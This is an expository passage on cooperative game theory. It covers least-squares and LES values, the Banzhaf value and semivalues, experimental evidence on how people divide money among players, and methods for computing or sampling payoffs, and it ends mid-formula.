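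Here C(n − 2, t − 1) counts the coalitions of size t that contain i but not j. The earlier formula for the difference between two LES payoffs has the same form, with b(s + 1)/[(n − 1)·C(n − 2, s)] in place of m(s + 1)/M. Since the differences and the total determine all the payoffs, the solution is the LES value with

b(s) = (n − 1)·m(s)·C(n − 2, s − 1)/M.

These weights are non-negative and average 1. Conversely, any non-negative weights b that average 1 come from m(s) = b(s)/C(n − 2, s − 1). The least-squares values are therefore exactly the LES values that satisfy coalitional monotonicity and covariance. Ruiz and colleagues proved this in 1998 with the inessential game property in place of covariance. Under that property, players get their stand-alone worths whenever each coalition earns the sum of its members' stand-alone worths. For linear values, this is equivalent to covariance.

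Equal division, the solidarity value and the egalitarian Shapley values with c < 1 are not in this family. If each player brings a fixed income to any coalition they join, paying players their own incomes fits every coalition perfectly, so the best fit doesn't redistribute income as these values do.

The Shapley value has b(s) = 1 for every coalition size s, so m(s) must be proportional to 1/C(n − 2, s − 1). The next table gives the weights for four players. Its last column shows the payoff of a null player in a game where the other three players earn 1 only if all three cooperate.

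| Value | m(1), m(2), m(3) | b(1), b(2), b(3) | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1, 1/2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Least-squares prenucleolus | 1, 1, 1 | 3/4, 3/2, 3/4 | 1/16 |
| ES | 1, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 1/4 |
| ENSC value | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 3 | −1/2 |
| Consensus value | 8, 1, 2 | 2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/8 |

With three players, equal weights m give the Shapley value. In the workshop, the squared excesses at its payoffs of 21, 9 and 0 add up to 324, compared with 432 for ES. For each player, the excesses of the coalitions containing that player add up to −18.

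### A misprint and a correction

In *The Least Square Values and the Shapley Value for Cooperative TU Games*, Dragan credits M. Keane with posing and solving the weighted problem in 1968. Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau published a general solution for positive weights in 1988, and Ruiz and colleagues named and axiomatised the family in 1998.

*Minimum Norm Solutions for Cooperative Games* (Kultti and Salonen, 2005) reports Keane's weights for the Shapley value as (s − 1)!(n − s − 1)!/(n − 1)!. This is 1/C(n − 2, s − 1) divided by n − 1, so it agrees with the formula above. But *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2018) mistakenly gives the reciprocal, C(n − 2, s − 1), as does a later version, *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Game* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2019).

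With three players, both formulas give the weights 1, 1, so a three-player example won't reveal the difference between them. With four players, the printed weights are 1, 2, 1, which lead to b = 1/2, 2, 1/2. The null player in the game from the last column of the table would then get 1/8, whereas the Shapley value gives it 0.

The 2018 version also corrects a claim by Ruiz and colleagues that the minimisation problem has exactly one solution for any choice of weights. Faigle and Grabisch point out that it may have none, or several. Suppose the weights depend only on group size. If we shift the payoffs by amounts d₁, …, dₙ that add up to 0, the quadratic part of the change in the objective is M·(d₁² + … + dₙ²). If M is positive, there is a unique minimum. If M is negative, there is no minimum, since large enough shifts lower the objective without limit. If only the whole group has a non-zero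 weight, M is 0 and every efficient division fits equally well. The minimum is unique whenever no weight is negative and some size below n has a positive weight.

### The least-squares prenucleolus

*The Least Square Prenucleolus and the Least Square Nucleolus* (Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo, 1996) gives all coalitions the same weight and minimises the variance of the excesses, to make them as equal as possible. Under any efficient payoff, a coalition and its complement together receive v(N), so the average excess is always the same. Minimising the variance therefore amounts to minimising the sum of the squared excesses.

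The least square prenucleolus is named after the prenucleolus, a non-linear rule that minimizes the largest excess, then the next largest, and so on. *On the least square prenucleolus for games with externalities* (Fiestras-Janeiro and Saavedra-Nieves, 2024) extends the least-squares version to games in which a coalition's worth also depends on how the other players group themselves.

Treating coalitions equally gives medium-sized coalitions most of the influence, because there are many more of them. With ten players, b(5) is about 2.46 and b(1) is about 0.035. The Shapley value instead gives each coalition size the same influence, so a single medium-sized coalition has much less influence.

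This difference can change which of two players receives more. Suppose that in a four-player game, player 2 alone earns 3, the coalitions {1, 3} and {1, 4} each earn 2, and every other coalition earns 0. Player 1's payoff exceeds player 2's by 1/4 under the least-squares prenucleolus, but falls short of it by 1/3 under the Shapley value.

Ruiz and colleagues turned this into an axiom. If player i's marginal contributions to the coalitions containing neither i nor j add up to at least as much as player j's, then i must get at least as much as j. The least-squares prenucleolus is the only value that satisfies this axiom together with efficiency, linearity and the inessential game property. The axiom is natural if all coalitions are equally important, but it assumes this, so someone who would weight coalition sizes equally has no reason to accept it.

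They also characterised the rule by a reduced game, together with the usual two-player rule that gives each player their stand-alone worth plus half the surplus. After some players leave with their payoffs, a coalition of some but not all of the remaining players can work with any of the departed players and pay them their payoffs. The coalition's worth in the reduced game is the average of what it keeps over all choices of departed players, so each departed player takes part with probability 1/2. In Sobolev's reduced game, which fits the Shapley value, this probability rises with the size of the coalition.

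### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf proposed in 1965 to measure voting power, is a player's average marginal contribution when all coalitions of the other players are equally likely:

Bᵢ(v) = [1/2ⁿ⁻¹] · the sum over all S without i of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The Banzhaf value isn't efficient. If three players can earn 1 only by working together, each gets 1/4, for a total of 3/4. If any two of them are enough to earn the 1, each gets 1/2, for a total of 3/2. This is acceptable for measuring influence but not for dividing money.

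Adding the same amount to every player's Banzhaf value so that the total becomes v(N) gives the least-squares prenucleolus. In the difference Bᵢ − Bⱼ, the worth of a coalition with i but not j has a coefficient of 2/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 1/2ⁿ⁻², because it enters Bᵢ with a plus sign and Bⱼ with a minus sign. With equal weights m(s) = 1, M is 2ⁿ⁻² and the payoff differences in the best fit have the same coefficients. The shifted Banzhaf value and the best fit are both efficient and have the same payoff differences, so they are identical.

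If a fourth player who contributes nothing joins the three who need each other, the Banzhaf values are 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. Splitting the missing 1/4 equally adds 1/16 to each, so the three players get 0.3125 each and the null player gets 0.0625. Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and Fiestras-Janeiro use this example in *The Least Square Nucleolus is a Normalized Banzhaf Value* but misprint the last payoff as 0.1875, which would bring the total to 1.125.

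The equal correction can also leave a player with less than it can earn alone. In an example by Kultti and Salonen, players 1, 2 and 3 each earn nothing alone, any two of them earn 3, and all three earn 7. Player 4 adds 1.25 to the coalition of all three and 1 to any smaller one. The Banzhaf values exceed the total of 8.25 by 3/8, so the correction subtracts 3/32 from each player. Player 4 ends with 15/16, although it can earn 1 alone. This is hard to defend, because no player's contribution falls as the coalition grows in this game. The Shapley value gives player 4 17/16.

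Ruiz and colleagues therefore also define the least-square nucleolus, which minimises the same sum but guarantees all players their stand-alone worths, provided that v(N) is at least the sum of these worths. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues show how to compute it when the correction would push someone below that guarantee. After subtracting the stand-alone worths, they lower all the Banzhaf values by the same amount, but stop at 0 for any player who reaches it. In one of their five-player examples, the ordinary correction gives player 1 a payoff of −0.0425 and player 2 a payoff of 0.0075. Raising player 1 to 0 reduces the others' payoffs enough that player 2 drops to 0 too. The guarantee makes the rule non-linear, so it isn't an LES value.

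The Banzhaf value is also a best fit if we drop the condition on the total and add an intercept, a constant that enters the predicted worth of every coalition, including the empty one. Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman proved this, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a short proof by derivatives. Faigle and Grabisch leave out the intercept when they describe the result, but without it the values can differ. If two players earn 1 together and nothing alone, the fit gives them 1/2 each with an intercept and 1/3 each without one. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) generalises the approach to coalitions with unequal weights.

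Feys finds the mixture of the Shapley value and equal division that is nearest to the Banzhaf value. This mixture is the Shapley value itself for two or three players and is slightly more egalitarian for four or more. With four players, his formula gives equal division a weight of only 1/58.

### Semivalues

The Banzhaf value is one of the semivalues, which Dubey, Neyman and Weber introduced in 1981. A semivalue assigns each player an average of its own marginal contributions. As *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) describes it, we draw a size k from 0 to n − 1 with probability w_k, then draw k of the other players at random and record what player i adds to them. The Shapley value has w_k = 1/n for every k, and the Banzhaf value has w_k = C(n − 1, k)/2ⁿ⁻¹.

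Semivalues satisfy the null player requirement but need not be efficient, whereas LES values are efficient but can violate that requirement. The Shapley value is the only member of both families, because Shapley's theorem shows that no other value satisfies all four of his axioms.

Adding an equal amount to every payoff turns any semivalue into a least-squares value. Let p(k) = w_k/C(n − 1, k) be the probability of each particular coalition of size k. The same subtraction as for the Banzhaf value then gives

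m(s) = p(s − 1) + p(s).

If w₀ = 1, for example, every player gets its stand-alone worth, and the equal correction leads to ES.

Ruiz and colleagues noted that some least-squares values don't arise in this way. One example with four players is the rule that uses only pairs, with m(1) = m(3) = 0. The formula would then require p(0) + p(1) = 0 and p(2) + p(3) = 0, so all the probabilities would have to be 0.

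We could instead multiply all of a semivalue's payoffs by a common factor so that they add up to v(N). Null players would still get nothing, but the factor depends on the game, so the rule would usually no longer be linear. It also fails when the original payoffs add up to 0 but v(N) is not 0.

### What a best fit justifies

Faigle and Grabisch prove that every linear value solves some least-squares problem with linear constraints. The one-line proof in an earlier version, *Least Square Approximations and Conic Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2015), is that the vector closest to φ(v) is φ(v) itself. The theorem also applies to the rule that gives all 30 to player 3, so being a "best fit" to some least-squares problem is not an objective reason to prefer a rule.

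Kultti and Salonen have a more demanding version, in which the payoffs must approximate the game itself. They prove that every efficient linear value φ with the inessential game property gives the best approximation for some measure of distance. However, they construct this measure from φ. The squared distance between v and a payoff vector x is the squared distance between φ(v) and x, plus an amount that doesn't depend on x. Tanino, in *One-Point Solutions Obtained from Best Approximation Problems for Cooperative Games*, notes that their theorem doesn't specify which measure leads to the Shapley value. He supplies one for dividends, but it is also built from the value, since its entries include each player's prescribed share of each dividend.

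The solidarity value is also a best fit if we change the worths being fitted. Every LES value is the Shapley value of a game with worths b(s)·v(S), so it is the best fit to those worths under Keane's weights. For the solidarity value, this means fitting the payoffs to half of what single players earn, a third of what pairs earn, and so on. The fit doesn't justify choosing these fractions.

Faigle and Grabisch allow negative weights, so even the size-based problem can produce strange rules. With m(1) = 3 and m(2) = −1, for example, the workshop payoffs are 15 for the owner, 3 for the salesman and 12 for player 3. Because m(2) is negative, a worse fit for pairs improves the objective, so "best fit" is not an accurate name for these payoffs.

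With non-negative weights, the least-squares approach implies coalitional monotonicity and covariance, so it does restrict the choice of value. The choice of m and the use of squares still need separate arguments. Squaring counts a coalition that gets 9 more than it can earn as much as one that gets 9 less, although only the second has a reason to leave. It also makes the rule linear, since the derivatives of the squares are linear in the worths and payoffs. Kultti and Salonen accept that anyone who rejects additivity will find little of interest in such solutions.

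Zhang, van den Brink and colleagues reach the same payoffs without squares in *Individual weighted excess and least square values*. They add up the weighted excesses of each player's coalitions and make the largest of these sums as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. For efficient payoffs, the players' sums have a fixed total, so the largest sum is minimized when all the sums are equal. The Lagrange multiplier gave the same condition. This is a better argument for readers who care about the worst-off player. But a gain in one coalition can still offset a shortfall in another, so a player's sum can be average even if the player belongs to a coalition that would do better on its own.

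## How people divide the total in experiments

In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (2020), de Clippel and Rozen asked 286 people, mostly students, to divide money among three others. They saw what each pair and the whole group could earn, and their own pay didn't depend on the division, so they could choose what they thought was fair. When players divide their own earnings, the division may not show what they think is fair, because a player may accept an unfair offer to avoid ending up with nothing.

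### Uninvolved deciders

The experiment had three versions. In the first, with 89 deciders, the recipients had earned virtual objects in a quiz, and certain combinations of objects were worth money. In the second, with 112 deciders, the recipients got the same objects by chance. In the third, 85 deciders read about three imaginary musicians who could perform as a duo or a trio, for amounts ten times as large.

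Everyone faced seven games in which no recipient earned anything alone. In one game, each pair earned 40 and the whole group earned 60. De Clippel and Rozen excluded the 12 people who split the 60 unequally. The table gives the average divisions in the other six games, with the musicians' amounts divided by 10.

| Game | v(12), v(13), v(23) | v(N) | Shapley value | Quiz version | Musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
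| 1 | 60, 0, 0 | 60 | 30, 30, 0 | 24.3, 24.4, 11.3 | 24.8, 25.6, 9.5 |
| 2 | 40, 40, 0 | 40 | 26.7, 6.7, 6.7 | 17.7, 11.4, 10.9 | 21.7, 8.9, 9.4 |
| 3 | 40, 40, 20 | 50 | 23.3, 13.3, 13.3 | 19.1, 15.2, 15.7 | 22.2, 14.1, 13.7 |
| 4 | 80, 60, 40 | 90 | 40, 30, 20 | 34.0, 29.0, 26.9 | 37.4, 29.6, 23.1 |
| 5 | 30, 15, 15 | 30 | 12.5, 12.5, 5 | 10.5, 11.1, 8.4 | 11.5, 11.6, 6.9 |
| 6 | 40, 40, 0 | 70 | 36.7, 16.7, 16.7 | 27.7, 21.6, 20.7 | 33.1, 18.2, 18.7 |

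Symmetry held well on average. Interchangeable recipients never received significantly different average amounts.

Additivity also did fairly well. Game 6 is game 2 with 30 more for the whole group, so each recipient should get 10 more. With three recipients in three versions, this gives nine comparisons, and only one showed a significant deviation. Game 3 is the average of game 2 and the symmetric game, which gives another nine comparisons, and two showed significant deviations. Both were in the musicians version, where 21 people chose (300, 100, 100) in game 3, the only division that gives every pair at least what it could earn by itself. To be consistent with additivity, these people needed to give recipient 1 the whole 400 in game 2, and only five did. Few individuals satisfied additivity exactly, so the support for it comes mainly from averages.

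The deciders' choices clearly violated the null player requirement. Recipient 3 contributes nothing in game 1 but received about a sixth to a fifth of the total on average. Depending on the version, 27% to 35% of deciders gave this recipient nothing, and 26% to 51% split the money equally.

De Clippel and Rozen then estimated how far people move from equal division towards the Shapley value. In game 2, for example, recipient 1's Shapley value is 100% more than an equal share, and the average decider in the quiz version gave 33% more. A regression over all seven games gives the Shapley value a weight of 0.37 in both the quiz and the chance versions, and 0.61 for the musicians. The fit is close, with an R² of at least 97.9% in each version.

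### What the good fit can't show

In a three-player game where nobody earns anything alone, b(1) has no effect on the payoffs. Every LES value then gives the same payoffs as a mixture of the Shapley value and equal division, with weight b(2) on the Shapley value. The regression therefore estimates only b(2), and this fit can't distinguish the egalitarian Shapley values, which are such mixtures, from other LES values with the same b(2).

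In these games, ES equals equal division, and the solidarity value equals a mixture with c = 1/3. The quiz estimate of c is 0.37, with a standard error of 0.04 when computed from individual choices, so it is compatible with the solidarity value. The musicians' estimate of 0.61 is too high to be compatible with it.

People also differ widely around the average. LES payoffs are linear in the weights, so if each person applied an LES value with their own weight, an LES value would still fit the average division perfectly. When de Clippel and Rozen allowed only the weights 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for the mixtures, equal division best described 38% of deciders in the quiz version, 51% in the chance version and 20% for the musicians. The Shapley value best described 5%, 11% and 20%, respectively. An estimate of 0.37 therefore averages over many people who ignore the pairs and others who give them a lot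 of weight.

### Games that separate the two weights

To estimate b(1), we need games in which some players can earn something alone. D'Eon and Larson (2020) used such games in two online experiments, reported in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*. After they removed careless answers, 75 participants remained in the first experiment and 74 in the second. Participants divided 60 gold pieces among three fictional players of a video game.

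In two of their games, player 3's payoff under an LES value depends on only one weight. In the "solo" game, players 1 and 2 earn 40 each alone, player 3 earns 10 alone, and every pair earns 60. Player 3's payoff is 20 − 10b(1). In the "pair" game, nobody earns anything alone, players 1 and 2 earn 45 together, and the other pairs earn 15. Player 3's payoff is 20 − 10b(2). If someone follows an LES value, one division in each game is enough to calculate both weights.

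| Value | Solo game | Pair game |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 25, 25, 10 | 25, 25, 10 |
| Mixture with c = 0.4 | 22, 22, 16 | 22, 22, 16 |
| Solidarity value | 22.5, 22.5, 15 | 21.7, 21.7, 16.7 |
| ES | 30, 30, 0 | 20, 20, 20 |
| ENSC value | 20, 20, 20 | 30, 30, 0 |
| ED | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |

At least 25 of the 75 participants divided the total equally in every game. The others departed further from equality in the solo game than in the pair game, and two similar sets of games gave the same result. A mixture with a fixed c can't explain this difference, because it departs equally far from equality in both games. The larger departure in the solo game is consistent with ES and the solidarity value, which both have b(1) greater than b(2).

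These games are much better for detecting ES than for detecting the solidarity value, because the solidarity value never differs from the mixture with c = 0.4 by more than one gold piece, and many participants preferred round numbers such as 5, 10 and 15.

The second experiment gives stronger evidence that solo earnings matter. In one game, player 1 earns 10 alone, while players 2 and 3 earn nothing alone. Players 1 and 2 earn 40 together, players 1 and 3 earn 10, players 2 and 3 earn 20, and all three earn 60. Every mixture gives players 1 and 2 the same amount, because both have a Shapley payoff of 25. But most participants favoured player 1 and treated players 2 and 3 roughly alike, as ES does with its division of (26.7, 16.7, 16.7), even though player 1 earns much more with player 2 than with player 3. Across the experiment, the main direction in which divisions departed from equality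 was compatible with a mixture in only three games, all with a null player. In those games, ES departs from equality in nearly the same direction as the mixtures.

ES is still not an accurate description of what people do. Some of the games differ only in that every player earns 5 more alone, which doesn't change the payoffs under any LES value. Yet participants changed their divisions significantly in one set of three such games. A non-linear rule such as proportional division can respond to this difference. It gives player 1 payoffs of 40, 33.3 and 30 in these three games, whereas ES gives 30 in all of them.

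D'Eon and Larson also searched for the values of b(1) and b(2) between −2 and 2 that best fitted each participant. They counted the weights as fitting if at most 5 of the 60 pieces went to the wrong player in any game. Only about 40% of participants met this limit, and most of these always divided equally. One careless answer among 11 or 17 is enough to fail the test, but the poor fit and the additivity violations together suggest that many people don't use fixed weights at all. They may look at pairs of players mainly when solo earnings don't already distinguish the players.

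Participants satisfied the weaker requirements more often. In the two experiments, 89% and 96% of divisions respected desirability, under which a player who is at least as useful as another gets at least as much. Only 11% of divisions gave null players nothing. One participant remarked that video game players usually split their loot evenly, so the setting may have encouraged equal division.

### Players who bargain freely

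When players bargain for themselves, a strong position should matter more. *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (Lu and Stancsics, 2024) tested this with 144 students in groups of three. Each group had five minutes to agree by chat on how to divide 100 points. In the main games, nobody could earn anything without player 1. Player 1 and one partner could earn Y points together, and all three together could earn 100.

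| Y | Shapley payoff of player 1 | Average payoff of player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.7 | 34.2 |
| 30 | 43.3 | 34.9 |
| 90 | 63.3 | 40.7 |

Equal division was the most common outcome for every Y. Part of player 1's small advantage at low Y is due to rounding, since many groups divided the points 34, 33, 33. At Y = 90, player 1 could have threatened to leave one partner out, but player 1's average payoff was far below the Shapley payoff. Player 1 got a high payoff only in groups that excluded someone.

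In a fourth game, two players earned 100 together and the third contributed nothing. This null player still received 20 on average, although the other two didn't need that player's consent.

Nobody earns anything alone here either, so an LES value gives player 1 a payoff of (100 + b(2)·Y)/3. If we ignore the groups that excluded someone, the average at Y = 90 corresponds to b(2) = 0.24, and the null player's payoff of 20 corresponds to b(2) = 0.4. These rough figures are closer to the quiz estimate than to the Shapley value's weight of 1. The players may not have shared the deciders' idea of fairness, though, because equal division is also an easy proposal to agree on when time is short.

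Other bargaining experiments found more support for the Shapley value. In a 1977 experiment by Murnighan and Roth, player 1 needed only one of two partners to earn the full amount, and the results were close to the Shapley value. Player 1 received less when the players could communicate more, which may explain part of the difference from the chat experiment.

### Mechanisms designed for the Shapley value

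Some bargaining procedures give selfish players their Shapley payoffs on average if everyone plays optimally. *An experiment on the Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022) compared two such procedures in four-player games with 176 students. In the tested version of Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, a proposer whose offer is refused always leaves with its stand-alone worth. In Eyal Winter's procedure, the players take turns demanding an amount for themselves, and a coalition can form as soon as its worth covers its members' demands.

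All players should cooperate under both procedures, but they did so in only 61.9% of groups under Hart and Mas-Colell's and 40.1% under Winter's. These figures include groups that left out only a null player. The main problem with Winter's procedure was that smaller coalitions formed before everyone had made a demand.

Among groups in which all four players cooperated, average payoffs under Winter's procedure did not differ significantly from the Shapley value in three of the four games. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, at least three players' averages differed significantly from it in every game, and the divisions were closer to equal. Proposers under Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure seemed reluctant to offer a null player nothing. The result for Winter's procedure excludes most groups, in which not all four players cooperated, perhaps because they wanted different divisions.

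The games also don't distinguish the Shapley value from ES well. In the first game, the stand-alone worths are 0, 5, 5 and 10, and the whole group earns 100. The Shapley payoffs are about (22.1, 23.8, 23.8, 30.4) and the ES payoffs are (20, 25, 25, 30), so average payoffs close to one are also close to the other. The game with a null player distinguishes them better, because ES gives that player 7.5 and the Shapley value gives 0.

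In *An experimental Nash program*, Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) later let 344 other students bargain over the same games with fewer rules. Players could make and withdraw offers or demands at any time for at least five minutes, and some groups could also chat. In the first game, all four players cooperated significantly more often than under either strict procedure. In the other games, the advantage depended on the version. Chat made equal division more common. One group without chat made three unequal proposals in the first game before everyone accepted 25 each.

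These players were less generous to null players than players in the three-player chat experiment were. The most common outcome in the null-player game was a three-player coalition that excluded the null player, even when chat was possible. We therefore can't infer what players will do under other rules from a willingness to share with unproductive people in one experiment.

*The effect of choosing a proposer through a bidding procedure* (2022), by Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, tested the bidding step used in the procedure for egalitarian Shapley values, but as part of a procedure for the Shapley value. In the 2023 version of *An experimental Nash program*, the team reports that choosing the proposer by bids led to less efficient outcomes than choosing at random. Average payoffs were also further from the Shapley value, even among groups that reached full cooperation. Winning bidders tended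 to propose divisions that favoured themselves, and the other players were more likely to refuse these, although in theory the bids compensate them.

### Larger groups

These experiments with uninvolved deciders had at most three recipients, and the bargaining mechanisms had four players. Estimates from such small groups can't determine an LES value for ten players, because its nine weights are independent of the two weights for three players.

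It could be hard to tell from small groups which named rule a person follows, even if they use the same one for every group size. If a person's choices in three-player games without solo earnings give b(2) = 1/3, they could be following either the solidarity value or the mixture with c = 1/3. Suppose instead that one member of a group of ten produces 100 alone and the others add nothing. The solidarity value then gives the producer 29.3, while the mixture gives 40. This gap is large enough to detect when people round to the nearest 5. D'Eon and Larson warn that tables of coalition worths become unwieldy for more than three players, but this game can be described in one sentence.

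## Computing and estimating the payoffs

A game with 20 players has 1,048,575 coalition worths. At one second each, computing them all takes about twelve days. Some worths take much longer. For example, when the players are data sets used to train a statistical model, computing each worth requires retraining the model. Some LES values depend on all the worths, while others depend on only a few.

### How many worths a rule needs

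Suppose we know nothing about a game in advance and can only look up the worth of one coalition at a time. To calculate the payoffs of an LES value, we need v(N) and the worth of every coalition whose size has a non-zero weight. We cannot do it with fewer worths, even if we choose each coalition after seeing the previous ones.

To prove this, suppose a method skips a coalition T of size t < n, where b(t) is not 0, and still gives the right payoffs. Raise v(T) by 1 and leave all other worths unchanged. The method looks up the same worths as before, so it gives the same payoffs. But each member of T should now get b(t)/[t·C(n, t)] more, and each outsider should get b(t)/[(n − t)·C(n, t)] less, so the method is wrong in the new game. It can't skip N either, because raising v(N) by 1 raises every payoff by 1/n.

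Coalitions whose size has weight 0 don't affect the payoffs, so the number of lookups is exactly

1 + the sum of C(n, s) over all sizes s < n with b(s) ≠ 0.

Changing v(T) affects members and outsiders alike, so a single player's payoff takes as many lookups as all the payoffs together.

| Value | Sizes below n with non-zero weight | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, solidarity value | all | 1,023 | 1,048,575 | 1,073,741,823 |
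| Average of ES and ENSC | 1 and n − 1 | 21 | 41 | 61 |
| ES | 1 | 11 | 21 | 31 |
| ENSC value | n − 1 | 11 | 21 | 31 |
| ED | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Computing an egalitarian Shapley value requires the worth of every coalition unless c = 0, so even a rule very close to equal division can take as much computation as the Shapley value.

LES payoffs depend only on v(N) and the mean worths at each coalition size, but with 20 players most of these means cover thousands of coalitions. Computing the payoffs takes less work if we can calculate the means without listing the coalitions, or if estimates of the means are good enough.

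### Games with a known structure

In weighted voting, each player has a whole number of votes, and a coalition is worth 1 if its members' votes reach a quota and 0 otherwise. To find the means, we only need to count the winning coalitions of each size, with and without each player.

Let c(s, w) be the number of coalitions with s members and w votes in total. Before we add any players, c(0, 0) = 1 and all other counts are 0. A player with p votes can join each existing coalition or stay out of it, so adding this player changes the count to

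c(s, w) + c(s − 1, w − p).

Once the counts include all players, we can remove any one of them. Suppose the player has p votes. Working up from the smallest size, we find the number of coalitions without the player that have s members and w votes by taking c(s, w) and subtracting the number without the player that have s − 1 members and w − p votes. With 50 players and 1,000 votes in total, adding everyone takes at most 2.5 million additions, and removing each player once takes about as many subtractions. A list of all the coalitions would have about 10¹⁵ entries.

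These counts can be used to compute every LES value. Suppose four players have 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes and the quota is 6. No player wins alone, every coalition of three wins, and the only winning pairs are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The payoffs are therefore 1/4 + b(2)/6, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4 − b(2)/6. The Shapley value gives (5/12, 1/4, 1/4, 1/12), the solidarity value gives (11/36, 1/4, 1/4, 7/36), and ES gives everyone 1/4.

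*Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2026) cites a 2000 article by Bilbao and colleagues for fast methods in voting games. It also cites a 1994 proof by Deng and Papadimitriou that computing the Shapley value exactly is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast for all games. The counting method is consistent with this because its table grows with the number of votes, and is far too large if the players have 15-digit numbers of votes.

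Games with few non-zero dividends are easy for another reason. The egalitarian coefficients give the payoffs directly from the dividends:

φᵢ(v) = (1/n) · the sum over all A of ε_a·d(A) + the sum over all A that contain i of (1 − ε_a)·d(A)/a,

where a is the number of players in A and ε_n = 0. The first sum is the same for everyone. If 20 players have dividends only as singles and pairs, for example, we need 210 worths to find all the dividends. The formula then gives the payoffs for any LES value, including the solidarity value. But we have to know in advance that larger coalitions have no dividends.

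The Shapley value needs even fewer worths in such a 2-additive game. The worth of a coalition S is the sum of the dividends inside it. If S leaves, the whole group loses these dividends and those of all pairs with one member in S. The Shapley value gives S half of each of these shared dividends, so

v(S) + v(N) − v(N without S) = 2 · (the total Shapley payoff of S).

Each coalition and its complement thus give one equation for the payoffs. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that the payoffs can be computed from v(N) and the worths of n − 1 independent coalitions and their complements. With 20 players, that makes 39 worths. If the coalitions are single players, each player's Shapley payoff is the average of its stand-alone worth and its marginal contribution to the whole group. In 2-additive games, the Shapley value is therefore the average of the ES and ENSC values.

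### What the cheap rules give up

We can ask the same question about any cheap rule: up to what size of dividend does it agree with the Shapley value? For k < n, an LES value equals the Shapley value on all k-additive games exactly when

the sum of b(t)·tʲ = the sum of tʲ for j = 0, 1, …, k − 1,

where both sums run over t = 1, …, n − 1.

The proof uses the egalitarian coefficients. The unanimity games of coalitions with at most k players are k-additive, and every k-additive game is a sum of multiples of them. The rule therefore agrees with the Shapley value on all these games exactly when ε_1, …, ε_k are 0. By the formula that converts weights into coefficients, ε_a = 0 means that

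the sum of C(t − 1, a − 1)·b(t) = the sum of C(t − 1, a − 1).

For a fixed a, C(t − 1, a − 1) is a polynomial in t of degree a − 1. The polynomials for a = 1, …, k are therefore linear combinations of 1, t, …, tᵏ⁻¹, and vice versa, so the two sets of conditions are equivalent. The condition for j = 0 is covariance, which requires the weights to average 1.

With 20 players, the right-hand sides for j = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 19, 190, 2,470 and 36,100. The average of ES and the ENSC value has b(1) = b(19) = 9.5. This meets the conditions for j = 0 and 1 but gives 3,439 instead of 2,470 for j = 2, so the average agrees with the Shapley value only up to pairs. If we also use coalition sizes 2 and 18, we can meet all four conditions with b(1) = b(19) = −19 and b(2) = b(18) = 28.5.

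| Sizes used, n = 20 | Weights | Worths needed | Agrees for k up to | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ES) | 19 | 21 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 19 | 9.5, 9.5 | 41 | 2 | yes |
| 1, 2, 18, 19 | −19, 28.5, 28.5, −19 | 421 | 4 | no |
| 5, 16 | 114/11, 95/11 | 20,350 | 3 | yes |
| all (Shapley value) | 1 | 1,048,575 | 19 | yes |

The four-size rule needs only 421 worths, but it would be hard to defend to the players. If a player's stand-alone worth rises by 1 and nothing else changes, that player's payoff falls by 0.95 and each other player's rises by 0.05. The rule can also be badly wrong in games where larger coalitions have dividends. If ten of the 20 players jointly earn 1, but only when all ten work together, the rule gives each of them −0.075 and each of the other ten 0.175.

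Avoiding negative weights requires many more worths. The first three conditions imply that the weighted average of (t − 10)² must be 30. For sizes 1 to 4 and 16 to 19, this square is at least 36. A rule with no negative weights must therefore use some size from 5 to 15, each of which has at least 15,504 coalitions. Sizes 5 and 16 are enough for k = 3, but using them takes about 48 times as many worths as the four-size rule.

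Whether agreement up to pairs is enough depends on the game. Pelegrina and colleagues used k-additive games to approximate 9- to 14-player games from data analysis. The approximations approached the correct Shapley payoffs slowly with k = 1 and k = 2, but much faster on most datasets with k = 3 and k = 4. In games like these, the average of ES and the ENSC value is unlikely to match the Shapley value closely for every player.

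### One sample for every rule

If we can't afford every worth, we can estimate the means. Draw a size s, draw a coalition of that size at random, and look up its worth. For each member, add the worth to the list for size-s coalitions with that player. For everyone else, add it to the list for size-s coalitions without that player. After enough draws, the averages of these lists are estimates of the means, and we can put them into the usual formula:

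φᵢ(v) = v(N)/n + (1/n) · the sum over s of b(s) · [mean with i − mean without i].

We apply the weights b only at the end, so we can use the same sample to compare the Shapley value with the solidarity value or to try different values of c. Each lookup also helps estimate every player's payoff, whereas a marginal contribution takes two lookups and helps estimate only one player's.

Li and Yu (2024), in *One Sample Fits All*, developed this method for semivalues, which are averages of a player's own marginal contributions. They don't discuss other LES values, but these use the same means, so the method works for them without changing the sampling. They first look up all coalitions of sizes 1 and n − 1, then sample only the sizes in between. This makes ES, the ENSC value and their average exact before the sampling starts.

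A drawback is that we have to store about 2n² means. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) needs only about n running totals, but we have to choose the rule before we start, because each total includes the rule's weights.

### How the weights affect the error

To see how large the error is, consider an estimator that adds up the contributions of single coalitions. Suppose we draw size s with probability q(s), and then a coalition S of that size. The estimated payoffs from this one draw are

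- v(N)/n + b(s)·v(S)/[q(s)·s] for each member of S
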